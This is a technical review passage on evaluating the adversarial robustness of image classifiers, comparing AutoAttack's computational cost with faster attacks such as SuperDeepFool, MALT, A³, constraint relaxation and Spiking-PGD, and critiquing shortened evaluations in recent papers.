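An image takes the full 9,700 passes only if it survives every part. Scionis and colleagues counted the passes AutoAttack made on 13 networks that they had not used to design their own attacks. Under the l2 and l-infinity norms, the average ranged from 192 passes per image, for a network with a robust accuracy of 0%, to 7,006, for one with 71.1%. The 26 results lie close to a straight line:

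passes per image ≈ 200 + 95 × robust accuracy in percent.

This line comes from arithmetic on the published figures; the paper does not state it. It is within 76 passes of each of the 26 results. A least-squares fit gives almost the same line, with 186 in place of 200 and 95.8 in place of 95.

Both numbers follow from the number of passes each part takes. Nearly every image goes through the first part, which takes 200 passes. An image that no part fools takes another 1,800 + 2,700 + 5,000 = 9,500, so each percentage point of such images adds 95 to the average. The agreement is this close partly because two errors offset each other. Images that the model misclassifies from the start take almost no passes, and images that only a later part can fool take more than 200.

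The first part apparently runs to the end even when it succeeds early. Otherwise the network with 0% robust accuracy would probably have taken far fewer than 192 passes per image.

For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the line gives about 11.5 million passes for a model with a robust accuracy of 10% and 68.5 million for one with 70%. Even the larger figure, an average of 6,850 passes per image, can be low compared with a long run of PGD. The developers' own evaluation of one defence used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, up to 72,000 passes per image, and gave a robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% from AutoAttack.

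### Leaving parts out

Melis and colleagues measured what each part contributes on four defended networks. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at an l-infinity limit of 8/255 after each part, with the average cumulative number of passes per image in brackets. The first three networks were adversarially trained, and the fourth uses k-winners-take-all.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | + targeted APGD | + FAB | + Square Attack |
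|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 71.4% (196) | 67.8% (1,440) | 67.8% (3,290) | 67.8% (6,683) |
| PreActResNet-18 | 61.2% (186) | 58.6% (1,260) | 58.6% (2,859) | 58.6% (5,792) |
| XCiT-L12 | 59.7% (195) | 58.2% (1,262) | 58.1% (2,848) | 58.1% (5,755) |
| ResNet-18, k-winners | 35.7% (142) | 24.4% (629) | 24.4% (1,267) | 13.5% (1,818) |

On the first network, FAB and Square Attack accounted for 78% of the passes and found no additional adversarial examples. Without them, the test would have taken about 9 minutes instead of 41. On the third network, FAB found one adversarial example in 1,000 images and Square Attack found none. Under the l2 norm, neither attack lowered the robust accuracy of any of the three adversarially trained networks.

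The straight line predicts the pass counts of these three networks to within 42 passes. The measured count for the fourth is 1,818, well above the predicted value of about 1,480, because many images went through both targeted attacks before Square Attack succeeded on them.

Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two APGD parts on ordinary robust models and running the full test only when the tester suspects gradient masking. But the tester may not suspect it. On the fourth network, the shorter test would have overstated robust accuracy by 11 points, and the full test would have taken only about 1,200 more passes per image. The other parts take the most passes on models where they turn out to be unnecessary.

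The recommendation also rests on four networks and one dataset, as the paper acknowledges. Croce and Hein's results on MNIST count against it. Square Attack was AutoAttack's strongest component, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks they tested. On eight of them, the full AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points lower than the better of the two APGD attacks.

A tester could compromise by running Square Attack on a random sample of the images that survive APGD. For the first network in the table, attacking all 678 survivors takes about 3.4 million passes, while attacking 100 of them takes 500,000. If Square Attack could fool 5% of the survivors, it would have a more than 99% chance of fooling at least one of those 100. If it fooled any, the tester could then run it on the rest.

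### Shortened evaluations in recent papers

Two papers from the summer of 2026 give examples of how researchers cut the evaluation further. Estimating how common such cuts are would require a large sample of papers.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a new final layer for adversarially trained networks. To save computation, Wang tests on 25% of the CIFAR images, reduces the attacks from 100 steps to 40, and omits FAB but keeps Square Attack. The shorter runs and the omission of FAB follow the published code of an earlier paper by other researchers.

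If Square Attack still uses 5,000 passes and APGD still uses nine targets, an image that survives every attack takes 5,800 passes instead of 9,700. For a model with 70% robust accuracy, the total falls from 68.5 million passes to about 10 million, mostly because the evaluation uses fewer images.

Each cut can hide something different:

- Using 2,500 images instead of 10,000 doubles the sampling error.
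- With 40 steps, APGD may start shrinking its step after 9 iterations instead of 22. It has less time to explore, and can miss images that a longer run would fool.
- Omitting FAB loses any image that only FAB can fool. Wang considers it too weak to matter for these models, and the results of Melis and colleagues support this for similar networks.

Wang estimates that the shortened test gives scores about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, and argues that comparisons remain valid because all models are tested with the same settings. But the estimate can only apply to the original networks, since the modified ones have no RobustBench scores. The error may well be larger for the modified networks, because their new layer compares an image with class averages computed partly from the labels that the original classifier assigns to the current batch of images. A tiny change can switch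 one of those labels and abruptly shift an average, and Wang acknowledges that this misleads gradient attacks.

Wang addresses this problem with additional attacks, which compute perturbations on the original classifier and on a smoothed version of the new layer, then try them on the actual model. The paper reports the lowest accuracy across all the attacks. This makes the evaluation more thorough than the cuts alone suggest, but it still doesn't show how many adversarial examples the shorter runs missed on the new layer. The claimed improvements on CIFAR range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. An additional error of half a point would cancel the smallest, which is about ten images out of 2,500, but would still leave most of the largest.

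In the second paper, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asks whether AI agents can carry out a written security audit of models that predict breast cancer or death in intensive care. The audit's main gradient-based test is single-step FGSM, one of four components of an overall security score. Another component is a simplified boundary attack, which uses only the model's outputs and walks from 50 starting points towards the opposite class.

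These models work on tables of patient data, not images. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, but some versions of the task use a random forest. A random forest combines many decision trees, so its output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The audit therefore computes the perturbation on a substitute model, and a failed attack may mean only that the substitute matched the forest poorly.

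Another problem is that developers trained the hardened models on FGSM perturbations, so good results against FGSM are expected and are little evidence of how the models would handle other attacks. For example, Tramèr and colleagues fooled a network trained against a one-step attack far more often by adding a random first step to that attack.

Eniolade notes that PGD is substantially stronger than FGSM. The agents used FGSM because the specification required it. Two of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, received perfect marks in all 18 of their runs, but the marks measure how accurately an agent follows the specification. Using PGD on the same substitute model would have added little computation, since models for this kind of tabular data are far smaller than the image networks for which AutoAttack takes thousands of passes.

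## Attacks that need fewer steps

On a single V100 graphics processor, a full AutoAttack run takes about 115 hours for one of the two most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench and 177 hours for the other, according to *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2025). Leaving out parts of AutoAttack shortens the run, but other researchers have tried to design attacks that find the same errors in fewer steps. Some attacks estimate the distance to the decision boundary to choose a sensible length for each step. Others look for the wrong class that is easiest to reach, start from better points, or stop working on images where success seems very unlikely.

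Each attack's developers ran almost all the tests of it described below, and chose the competing attacks and the settings. Most of the models they attacked were adversarially trained and had usable gradients, which is the easiest case for an attack that follows gradients. Cinà and colleagues' benchmark independently ranks several of these attacks.

### Estimating the distance to the boundary

PGD takes a step of the same size whether the boundary is near or far. DeepFool, from 2016, calculates the step instead, treating the boundary as flat, as FAB does. Under the l2 norm, the estimated distance from x to the boundary is the margin f(x) divided by the length of its gradient. A margin of 0.6 and a gradient norm of 2 give a distance of 0.3. DeepFool moves that far against the gradient:

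xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − f(xₜ) / ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² · ∇f(xₜ).

The norm is squared because the gradient itself has length 2, so multiplying the gradient by 0.6/4 = 0.15 produces a move of 0.3. A network isn't linear, so DeepFool recalculates both numbers at the new point and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, it moves towards the boundary it estimates is nearest.

In the earlier masking example, which has a single input value t, PGD with steps of 2 got stuck near t = 0, where the margin is 1 and the slope is −0.1. DeepFool divides the margin by the slope and jumps to t = 10, where the margin is 2.7 and the slope is 0.2. Its second step goes back to t = −3.5, and its third reaches the boundary at t = −6.5.

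DeepFool is fast, but its perturbations are larger than necessary. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found two reasons in *SuperDeepFool*. First, DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, which can lie beyond the boundary. Most of its perturbations still caused misclassification after being shrunk by several percent. Second, it approaches the boundary at a slant. The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, so the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal should be 1, but for DeepFool it averaged 0.14 on a ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees.

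SuperDeepFool corrects the direction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the boundary's normal w at the point x̃ where DeepFool stopped, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖²) · w.

Suppose DeepFool has moved an input with two values by (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5, and the boundary there is a horizontal line. The normal is (0, 1), so projecting the move onto it gives (0, 0.4), which reaches the same line but is 20% shorter. If the boundary is curved and the new point is still classified correctly, SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool again from there. The average cosine on the ResNet-18 rose to 0.72.

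An attack can also start on the far side of the boundary. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from the closest test image that the model puts in another class. A binary search of up to ten steps between that image and the original finds a point on the boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary towards the original. At each step it computes the gradient of the margin, treats the boundary as flat, and solves a small optimisation problem to find the point closest to the original that lies on the flattened boundary, has valid pixel values and is within a set radius of the current point. In the example with the horizontal boundary, an attack that starts at (3, 0.4) with a radius of 1 reaches (0, 0.4) in three steps, and the distance to the original falls from 3.03 to 0.4.

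This route avoids the area around the original image, where masking is often worst. Brendel and colleagues tested six models, five of them with defences. Under the l2 norm, their attack came close to its final result after about 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini and Wagner's attack often needed several hundred iterations. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the median perturbation was 1.15 for their attack and 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's. Under the l-infinity norm, their attack reduced an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy to 37.0%, compared with 51.0% under PGD. But on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the two attacks were almost equal (57.0% and 57.1%).

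The figure of 10 to 20 queries does not include tuning, since Brendel and colleagues picked the best setting separately for each query count. The attack's performance dropped by 15 to 19% with one setting and one run instead of eight settings and five runs each. The paper also predates AutoAttack, so its comparisons with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's attack are now mainly of historical interest.

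The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), from 2021, searches from both sides of the decision boundary. It keeps a limit on the size of the perturbation. Each iteration takes a gradient step that lowers the margin, then projects the result back inside the limit. FMN shrinks the limit slightly if the model errs and expands it otherwise. With a 5% adjustment, a limit of 1.00 becomes 0.95 after a success and 1.05 after a failure. The limit settles near the smallest size that fools the model, and the same method applies to all four norms.

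Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these minimum-norm attacks under the l2 norm. The table gives the median perturbation, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets. The ALMA attack balances perturbation size against misclassification, using weights it adjusts as it runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary network | ImageNet, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 1.36 (34) |
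| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.81 (900) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.80 (49) |

SuperDeepFool's perturbations are barely smaller than those of the best competitors, so its main advantage is speed. That advantage is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran FMN, FAB and ALMA with budgets of 100 and 1,000 iterations and reported the better result. FMN may have come close to 0.82 long before it had computed 1,000 gradients.

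A short run isn't always enough for FMN. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, it fooled the network on 67.8% of images after 100 iterations and on 89% after 1,000. SuperDeepFool fooled the same network on every image with 52 gradients. ALMA also succeeded on every image, using 1,000 gradients, and found smaller perturbations than SuperDeepFool (a median of 1.26 against 1.37).

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the targeted APGD attack in AutoAttack with SuperDeepFool and compared the modified test with the original. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at an l2 limit of 0.5, the modified test used 430 to 720 gradients per image, compared with 720 to 1,470 for AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower under the modified test on four models, equal on one and 0.8 points higher on the last. On two models it was about 4 points lower, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's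 remark that SuperDeepFool and targeted APGD differed on only a few of 1,000 images.

Counting gradients also leaves out most of AutoAttack's computation, because Square Attack uses only forward passes. If Square Attack still runs on every image that survives the earlier attacks, it takes an average of about 3,100 forward passes per image on a model with 62% robust accuracy. The largest reduction in gradients was almost threefold, but the reduction in total passes must then have been much smaller.

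### Choosing which class to attack

AutoAttack's targeted APGD attack tries nine wrong classes in turn, for 100 steps each. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, examined how many of those runs are necessary. Their attack ranks the wrong classes by the probability the model gives them on the original image. It attacks the first class, moves to the second only if that fails, and stops after a set number of classes. It uses APGD's step-size rule, but its loss is z_t − z_y, the target's logit minus the correct class's logit, without the denominator in APGD's loss.

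The fast version tries three classes with 20 steps each, which takes at most 120 passes. The longest version tries nine classes with 100 steps each. Gao and colleagues state that the fast version performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the time. They tested adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks at an l-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives robust accuracy, followed by the running time in seconds in brackets.

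| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, untargeted parts | 46.43% (3,885) | 23.07% (2,187) | 48.44% (11,146) |
| AutoAttack, targeted parts | 46.12% (5,970) | 22.53% (2,967) | 47.36% (25,116) |
| Minimum-margin, 3 classes, 20 steps | 46.69% (126) | 22.98% (91) | 49.15% (332) |
| Minimum-margin, 9 classes, 100 steps | 46.11% (1,421) | 22.53% (746) | 47.29% (4,431) |

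The 3% running time is relative to the first row, in which the DLR and FAB attacks have no target class. The standard version of AutoAttack uses targeted attacks and is closer to the second row. Compared with that row, the fast attack misses some errors and so overstates robust accuracy, by about half a point on the CIFAR sets and by 1.8 points on SVHN. On these networks, the longest version matches targeted AutoAttack on all three datasets in 18 to 25% of its running time.

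The fast version is probably more useful during training, where a small loss of strength matters less. When Gao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples from the fast version instead of PGD, accuracy under targeted AutoAttack rose from 46.1% to 47.1%, but generating the examples took about twice as long.

Ranking target classes by probability works badly if the most probable wrong class is hard to reach. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) ranks them by DeepFool's distance estimate instead. For each of the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, MALT divides the gap between the correct logit and the class's logit by the norm of the difference between their gradients. If one class's logit is 1 below the correct one and the norm is 2, while another's is 3 below and the norm is 10, the estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.3. MALT therefore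 attacks the second class first, although the model gives it a lower probability. It runs APGD with the DLR loss against the nine nearest classes. In two of the paper's ImageNet examples, the attack succeeded with the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, which AutoAttack never targets.

MALT computes its ranking once, at the original image, so it relies on the gradients staying similar between there and the decision boundary. Melamed and colleagues prove that a version of this condition holds for two-layer networks if the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. In their measurements on two robust networks, gradients changed little along random directions and more along adversarial ones. The logits also looked less linear for one image on which AutoAttack could not fool the network. They suspect that this is typical of difficult images, where the choice of target matters most.

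The ranking takes up to 100 backward passes and the nine APGD runs take 1,800 passes, for a total of 1,900. Melamed and colleagues count 9,727 for AutoAttack. They tested nine RobustBench models under the l-infinity norm:

| Dataset and limit | Models | Speed-up in running time | Robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 4 | 3.4 to 3.9 times | 0 to 0.07 points lower |
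| ImageNet, 4/255 | 5 | 4.9 to 5.2 times | 0.02 to 0.06 points lower |

The differences amount to one to three images out of 5,000 on ImageNet and at most seven out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100. MALT also succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did. It saves time by leaving out three of AutoAttack's four parts, not by better targeting, since the remaining part, a targeted APGD attack, also takes 1,800 passes. MALT's ranking of target classes makes up for the few errors that the other three parts would have found on these models. On CIFAR-10 the ranking could not add any new targets, because nine runs already cover every wrong class.

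*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents the probability margin attack (PMA), which maximises p_max − p_y, the probability of the leading wrong class minus that of the correct class. The gradient of this loss weights each class's logit according to the current probabilities. If the correct class has probability 0.5, the leading wrong class 0.3 and a third class 0.2, the gradient pushes the correct logit down with weight 0.40 and the other two up with weights 0.36 and 0.04. Once the two leading classes are level at 0.4, the weights become 0.40, 0.40 and 0. PMA therefore raises the logits of several wrong classes at first and concentrates on one near the boundary, where its gradient has the same direction as the plain logit margin's.

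PMA takes 100 steps, or 200 passes. The first 25 steps use only one of the two probabilities, and the rest use the difference between them. In each of these two stages, the step size shrinks from 2ε to almost zero. The first stage is meant to alternate between the two probabilities from one restart to the next, but Xie and colleagues used a single start in their main tests, and with a single start their formula selects only the correct class's probability.

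They attacked 29 of the top RobustBench models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and report that PMA consistently beats other individual attacks. This claim does not cover AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. For more thorough tests, they propose two ensembles that combine PMA with other attacks. Gao and colleagues had earlier found the probability margin slightly worse than the logit margin. With 20 steps against each wrong class, the probability margin succeeded on 5,172 CIFAR-10 images and the logit margin on 5,219. Both results may be right, because raising the scores of other classes might help an untargeted attack but does not help one with a fixed target.

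The probability margin saturates as cross-entropy does, so PMA would get no gradient from a network with defensive distillation unless the tester rescaled the logits first. Tests on adversarially trained models would hardly reveal this weakness. The plain logit margin would still work on a distilled network.

With 200 passes per image, Xie and colleagues could attack ImageNet models on a million pictures from a collection of captioned web images, using 200 million passes in total. AutoAttack would need about 5.9 billion for a model with 60% robust accuracy, by the straight-line estimate. They report a significant gap between robustness on these pictures and on the standard ImageNet test images. Sample size can't explain much of the gap, because 5,000 images already give a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The web pictures probably differ from ImageNet's in content or label quality.

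### Better starting points and fewer hopeless images

Restarting an attack from random points takes the same amount of computation for every image and doesn't use the results of earlier runs. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), which uses the results of the first run to plan later runs.

A³ builds on a method that uses the model's outputs to randomise the attack's starting point. The method draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and takes a few gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits. A weight of −0.6 for the correct class and 0.8 for a rival moves the image towards that rival before the main attack begins. Liu and colleagues recorded the weights that had led to successful attacks on 11 defended models and found that they differed from model to model.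 Some models were easier to fool from starts that lowered the correct class's logit, and others from starts that first raised it. They suggest gradient masking as a reason why raising it helped.

The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The first run uses random weights and 25 attack steps, and A³ records the weights for every image it fools.
2. For each class, A³ adds up the recorded weights and keeps the sign of the sum.
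3. In later runs, it draws the correct class's weight mostly from the side that worked before. One other class gets a weight of 0.8 or −0.8 according to its recorded sign, and the rest stay random.
4. Before each new run, A³ sorts the images by their loss and drops those with the lowest, which are the furthest from being misclassified. It drops 10% before the second run, 20% before the third, and eventually 97%.
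5. The images that remain get five more steps in each run, up to 50.

Abandoned images count as robust, so abandoning them could inflate the measured robust accuracy. But in Liu and colleagues' tests on 35 CIFAR-10 models and 12 CIFAR-100 models under the l-infinity norm, A³ always gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average. It used about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and a fifth of its backward passes. An early version of the method placed first among 1,681 teams in a 2021 competition on attacking defended models.

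Pan and colleagues drop images too, but their constraint relaxation attack (CR) also lets the perturbation temporarily exceed the limit. An image stuck at the edge of the allowed region may get past an obstacle by moving outside the region. CR first runs PGD to rank the wrong classes, then attacks the top-ranked ones in turn for up to 150 iterations each.

At a limit of 8/255, CR uses a step of 4/255 for the first 30 iterations. For ten of them, it lets the perturbation grow to as much as 12/255. The limit then returns to 8/255, except for one iteration at 4/255 that acts as a partial restart. In the next 30 iterations the step is 2/255, so the temporary limits are 10/255 and 6/255, and so on. After every step, CR clips a copy of the image to the true limit and checks whether the model misclassifies it, so any adversarial example it returns is valid. CR starts up to five times, and after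 the first start it continues only with images that came close to being misclassified.

CR gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models, with about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. The typical difference on the leading CIFAR-10 models is 0.1 points, or ten images in 10,000. CR's extra successes do not seem to be due to chance. On one model, it succeeded on 18 images where AutoAttack had failed. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed on ten of them every time.

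The relaxed limit contributes little to the reduction in passes. Without this limit, CR's robust accuracy was 0.1 to 0.3 points higher on six models, which put it within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. Most of the reduction must therefore come from the choice of targets, stopping at the first success, and dropping images.

The table compares the two attacks on five of the CIFAR-10 models that appear in both papers, with total passes per image in brackets.

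| Defence and network | AutoAttack | A³ | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULAT, WideResNet-70-16 | 65.88% | 65.78% (669) | 65.74% (188) |
| Fixing Data, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.25% | 64.19% (658) | 64.18% (187) |
| ULAT, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.80% | 62.70% (638) | 62.71% (195) |
| AWP, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.04% | 59.98% (610) | 59.98% (194) |
| Geometry, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.64% | 59.53% (610) | 59.12% (258) |

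On the first four models, CR finds almost as many errors as the older attack with less than a third of the passes. It also gave lower robust accuracy than MALT on three of the four CIFAR-100 models in Melamed and colleagues' test. By these figures, CR outperforms the earlier attacks on adversarially trained models.

On the Geometry model, CR is 0.4 points below A³, although the two agree closely elsewhere. Liu and colleagues attacked this model at a limit of 0.031, as its developers had done, while Pan and colleagues say they used 8/255, or about 0.0314. The model loses roughly 1 point of accuracy for each 0.001 of perturbation, so the larger limit could account for most of the difference.

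The reported number of passes also doesn't match the published algorithm, in which an image that CR never fools goes through all 150 iterations for at least one target. On a model with 67.55% robust accuracy, that comes to at least 101 backward passes per image on average, but the paper reports 62. The code probably stops attacking some images earlier than the description says. Even if the true count were several times higher, CR would still need far fewer passes than AutoAttack's 6,666 on that model.

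### Models with misleading gradients

These attacks save much less computation on models that seem to mask their gradients. Four of the 35 CIFAR-10 defences in Liu and colleagues' test looked strong under PGD with 100 iterations, but better attacks removed between a third and nearly all of that apparent robustness. The table gives passes per image in brackets.

| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | A³ |
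|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 54.63% | 36.62% (3,820) | 36.31% (1,646) |
| Interpolation | 66.72% | 36.45% (3,850) | 36.21% (1,673) |
| Sensible | 56.04% | 34.22% (3,600) | 34.00% (1,591) |
| Regularization | 52.77% | 1.35% (540) | 0.89% (333) |

A³ still finds more errors than AutoAttack here, but it uses about half as many passes, compared with a tenth as many on AWP. The learned starting directions also matter far more. In a separate test with 150 iterations, the Interpolation model's accuracy was 42.5% with random directions and 40.0% with learned ones. When Liu and colleagues reversed the learned directions, accuracy rose to 55.5%. The same reversal raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points on seven adversarially trained models.

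AutoAttack can also be weaker than CR on unusual defences. Among the 30 leading CIFAR-10 models, the gap between the two attacks was largest for adaptive smoothing, a defence that blends the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. CR reduced its robust accuracy to 67.35%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 68.06%.

But the minimum-margin attack, MALT, PMA, A³ and CR all rely on gradients, and none includes a search like Square Attack's, so they could miss errors like those that only Square Attack found on the k-winners-take-all network.

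## Attacks that make each step cheaper

Even an attack with only a few steps runs the whole network forwards and backwards at each step. Two recent methods reduce the computation within a step. Spiking-PGD, from Hou and colleagues, skips parts of the forward pass whose results would barely change. Gradient prediction, from Ciosek and colleagues, stops the forward pass partway and replaces the backward pass with a linear formula.

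A count of whole passes doesn't capture either saving, so both papers define cost in their own way.

### How little changes between PGD steps

Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before it. Hou and colleagues ran PGD on two ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and measured how far each layer's input a moved from one step to the next, relative to its size:

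‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖.

The table gives this change for three of the 18 layers. The input to layer 1 is the image itself.

| Layer | Training | First change | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| | Adversarial | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 9 | Ordinary | 24.1% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| | Adversarial | 4.3% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 17 | Ordinary | 46.7% | 16.4% | 9.8% |
| | Adversarial | 9.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

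On the adversarially trained network, the activations nearly stop changing after three or four steps, probably in part because of the perturbation limit. With steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. On the ordinary network, activations in the deeper layers keep changing by almost 10% per step, so there is less repetition to exploit.

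The forward computation changes much less from step to step than the backward computation does. Hou and colleagues write that the gradients settle just as quickly, but their measurements don't support this. At the tenth measurement, the gradient still changed by more than 40% per step in 11 layers of the ordinary network, and by more than 13% in 12 layers of the adversarially trained one.

### Reusing a layer's output

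Spiking-PGD decides separately for each layer and each step whether to compute the layer's output o or to keep the old one. With a threshold ρ, the rule is

oₜ = oₜ₋₁ if t > 1 and ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖ ≤ ρ,

and otherwise the network computes oₜ from aₜ as usual. The rule applies to linear operations such as convolutions, which account for most of the computation in a network like ResNet-18.

Suppose a layer has inputs a₁ and a₂ and outputs 2a₁ − a₂. At one step the inputs are (3, 4), so the output is 2. At the next step they are (3.06, 4.08), a relative change of 0.1/5.1, or about 2%. With ρ = 0.03 the layer reuses the output 2, although the correct value is now 2.04. With ρ = 0.01 it recomputes the output and gets 2.04.

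The name refers to spiking neural networks, whose units output nothing until their input crosses a threshold. Hou and colleagues attacked ordinary networks, whereas *Timestep-Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks Through Timestep-Level Backpropagation* presents a faster attack on spiking ones.

Although the paper doesn't discuss this, small changes can accumulate unnoticed because the rule compares each input with the one from the previous step, not with the one that produced the stored output. With ρ = 0.03, an input could change by 2.9% at every step without ever triggering a new computation.

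The first layer also matters more than the others. If it keeps its old output, every later layer receives the same input as before and keeps its output too, so the loss and gradient don't change. The attack can still move the image further, but only in the same direction.

Hou and colleagues support the approach with a short proof. With 20 steps and 18 layers, there are 360 decisions about whether to compute or reuse, and so 2³⁶⁰ possible schedules. Stopping PGD early corresponds to a schedule in which every layer computes up to some step and none does afterwards, so the best schedule must be at least as good as the best early stop for the same amount of computation. But the proof does not guarantee that a single threshold finds the best schedule or even improves on an early stop, which has to be tested experimentally.

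### Restoring the gradient

Reuse creates a problem in the backward pass. Software for training networks computes gradients by following each output back to the inputs that produced it. A stored output came from an earlier step's inputs, so it has no connection to the current ones, and the software returns a gradient of zero. If the first layer reuses its output, the gradient for the whole image is zero and PGD stops moving. The attacker would then have the same problem as with a saturated network, even if the network had no defence.

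Spiking-PGD adds the missing connection by hand. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the stored output and multiplies it by the transposed weights of the layer, just as the backward pass would have done for a freshly computed output:

∇ₐL ≈ Wᵀ ∇ₒL.

Suppose the loss in the example above rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in the output. The weights are (2, −1), so the surrogate gradient is 0.5 × (2, −1) = (1, −0.5), whereas the software would have returned (0, 0). The error in the surrogate gradient comes from evaluating the rest of the network at an output of 2 instead of 2.04. The linear layer causes no error, since its weights are the same whatever the input.

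The attack was much stronger with the surrogate gradient than without it, especially at low budgets, when the network reuses most of its outputs.

### Equal cost, depending on the count

Hou and colleagues compared Spiking-PGD with PGD and two closely related attacks on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They set the computation used by a 20-step attack at 100%. They reduced computation by running the other attacks for fewer steps and by raising Spiking-PGD's threshold.

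At every compute budget shown in the paper's plots, Spiking-PGD reduced the models' accuracy more than the other attacks did, and the gap was largest at small budgets. It saved more computation at a perturbation limit of 2/255 than at 8/255, since smaller perturbations change the activations less. It also beat PGD at most of the budgets tested when the attack altered links in a network of scientific citations instead of image pixels.

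In the slides for the paper's conference version, Hou and colleagues add AutoAttack to the comparison and report that it does worse than the other attacks at equal budgets. This is weak evidence about AutoAttack's strength, because its first part alone takes 100 steps and could not finish within a budget of 20.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with PGD is that 30% of the computation means different things for the two attacks. PGD reaches 30% by running 6 steps instead of 20, which saves both forward and backward passes. For Spiking-PGD, the figure is the share of full-precision operations that the network carried out, and it apparently counts only the layers whose outputs were recomputed. The surrogate gradient still requires a multiplication by the transposed weights at every reused layer, so the backward pass takes about as long as it would without reuse.

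| Attack at "30% cost" | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 6 steps | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Spiking-PGD, 20 steps | equivalent of 6 | 20 | 26 |

If this reading is right, a fair comparison would give PGD 13 steps instead of 6. Even if Spiking-PGD reused every output after the first step, it would still take 21 of the original 40 passes, so it can save at most 19. Hou and colleagues give no running times that could resolve this. Spiking-PGD may still be better than PGD at equal running time, but the published curves don't show that it is.

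The conference slides also suggest extending the method to black-box attacks that estimate gradients. These attacks run only forward passes, so reuse could save a larger share of their computation. But reuse requires access to the network's layers, which a real black-box attacker doesn't have, so it could only help a tester simulating such an attack on their own model.

### Activation reuse during training

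In adversarial training, Hou and colleagues either kept the threshold constant or started it at 0.1 and lowered it to zero over 200 rounds through the training data:

ρ(t) = 0.1 × (e^(−λt/200) − e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

A larger λ lowers the threshold sooner. Halfway through training, it is 0.038 for λ = 1 and 0.018 for λ = 3. The model therefore trains on rough perturbations early on and nearly exact ones at the end. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

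| Threshold | Share of operations | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD) | 100% | 80.2% | 48.8% |
| Falling, λ = 3 | 55.7% | 81.1% | 48.9% |
| Constant, 0.025 | 45.2% | 80.5% | 48.8% |
| Falling, λ = 2 | 44.1% | 82.3% | 47.5% |
| Constant, 0.03 | 32.1% | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| Falling, λ = 1 | 28.4% | 85.3% | 43.7% |
| Constant, 0.05 | 14.3% | 86.5% | 37.6% |

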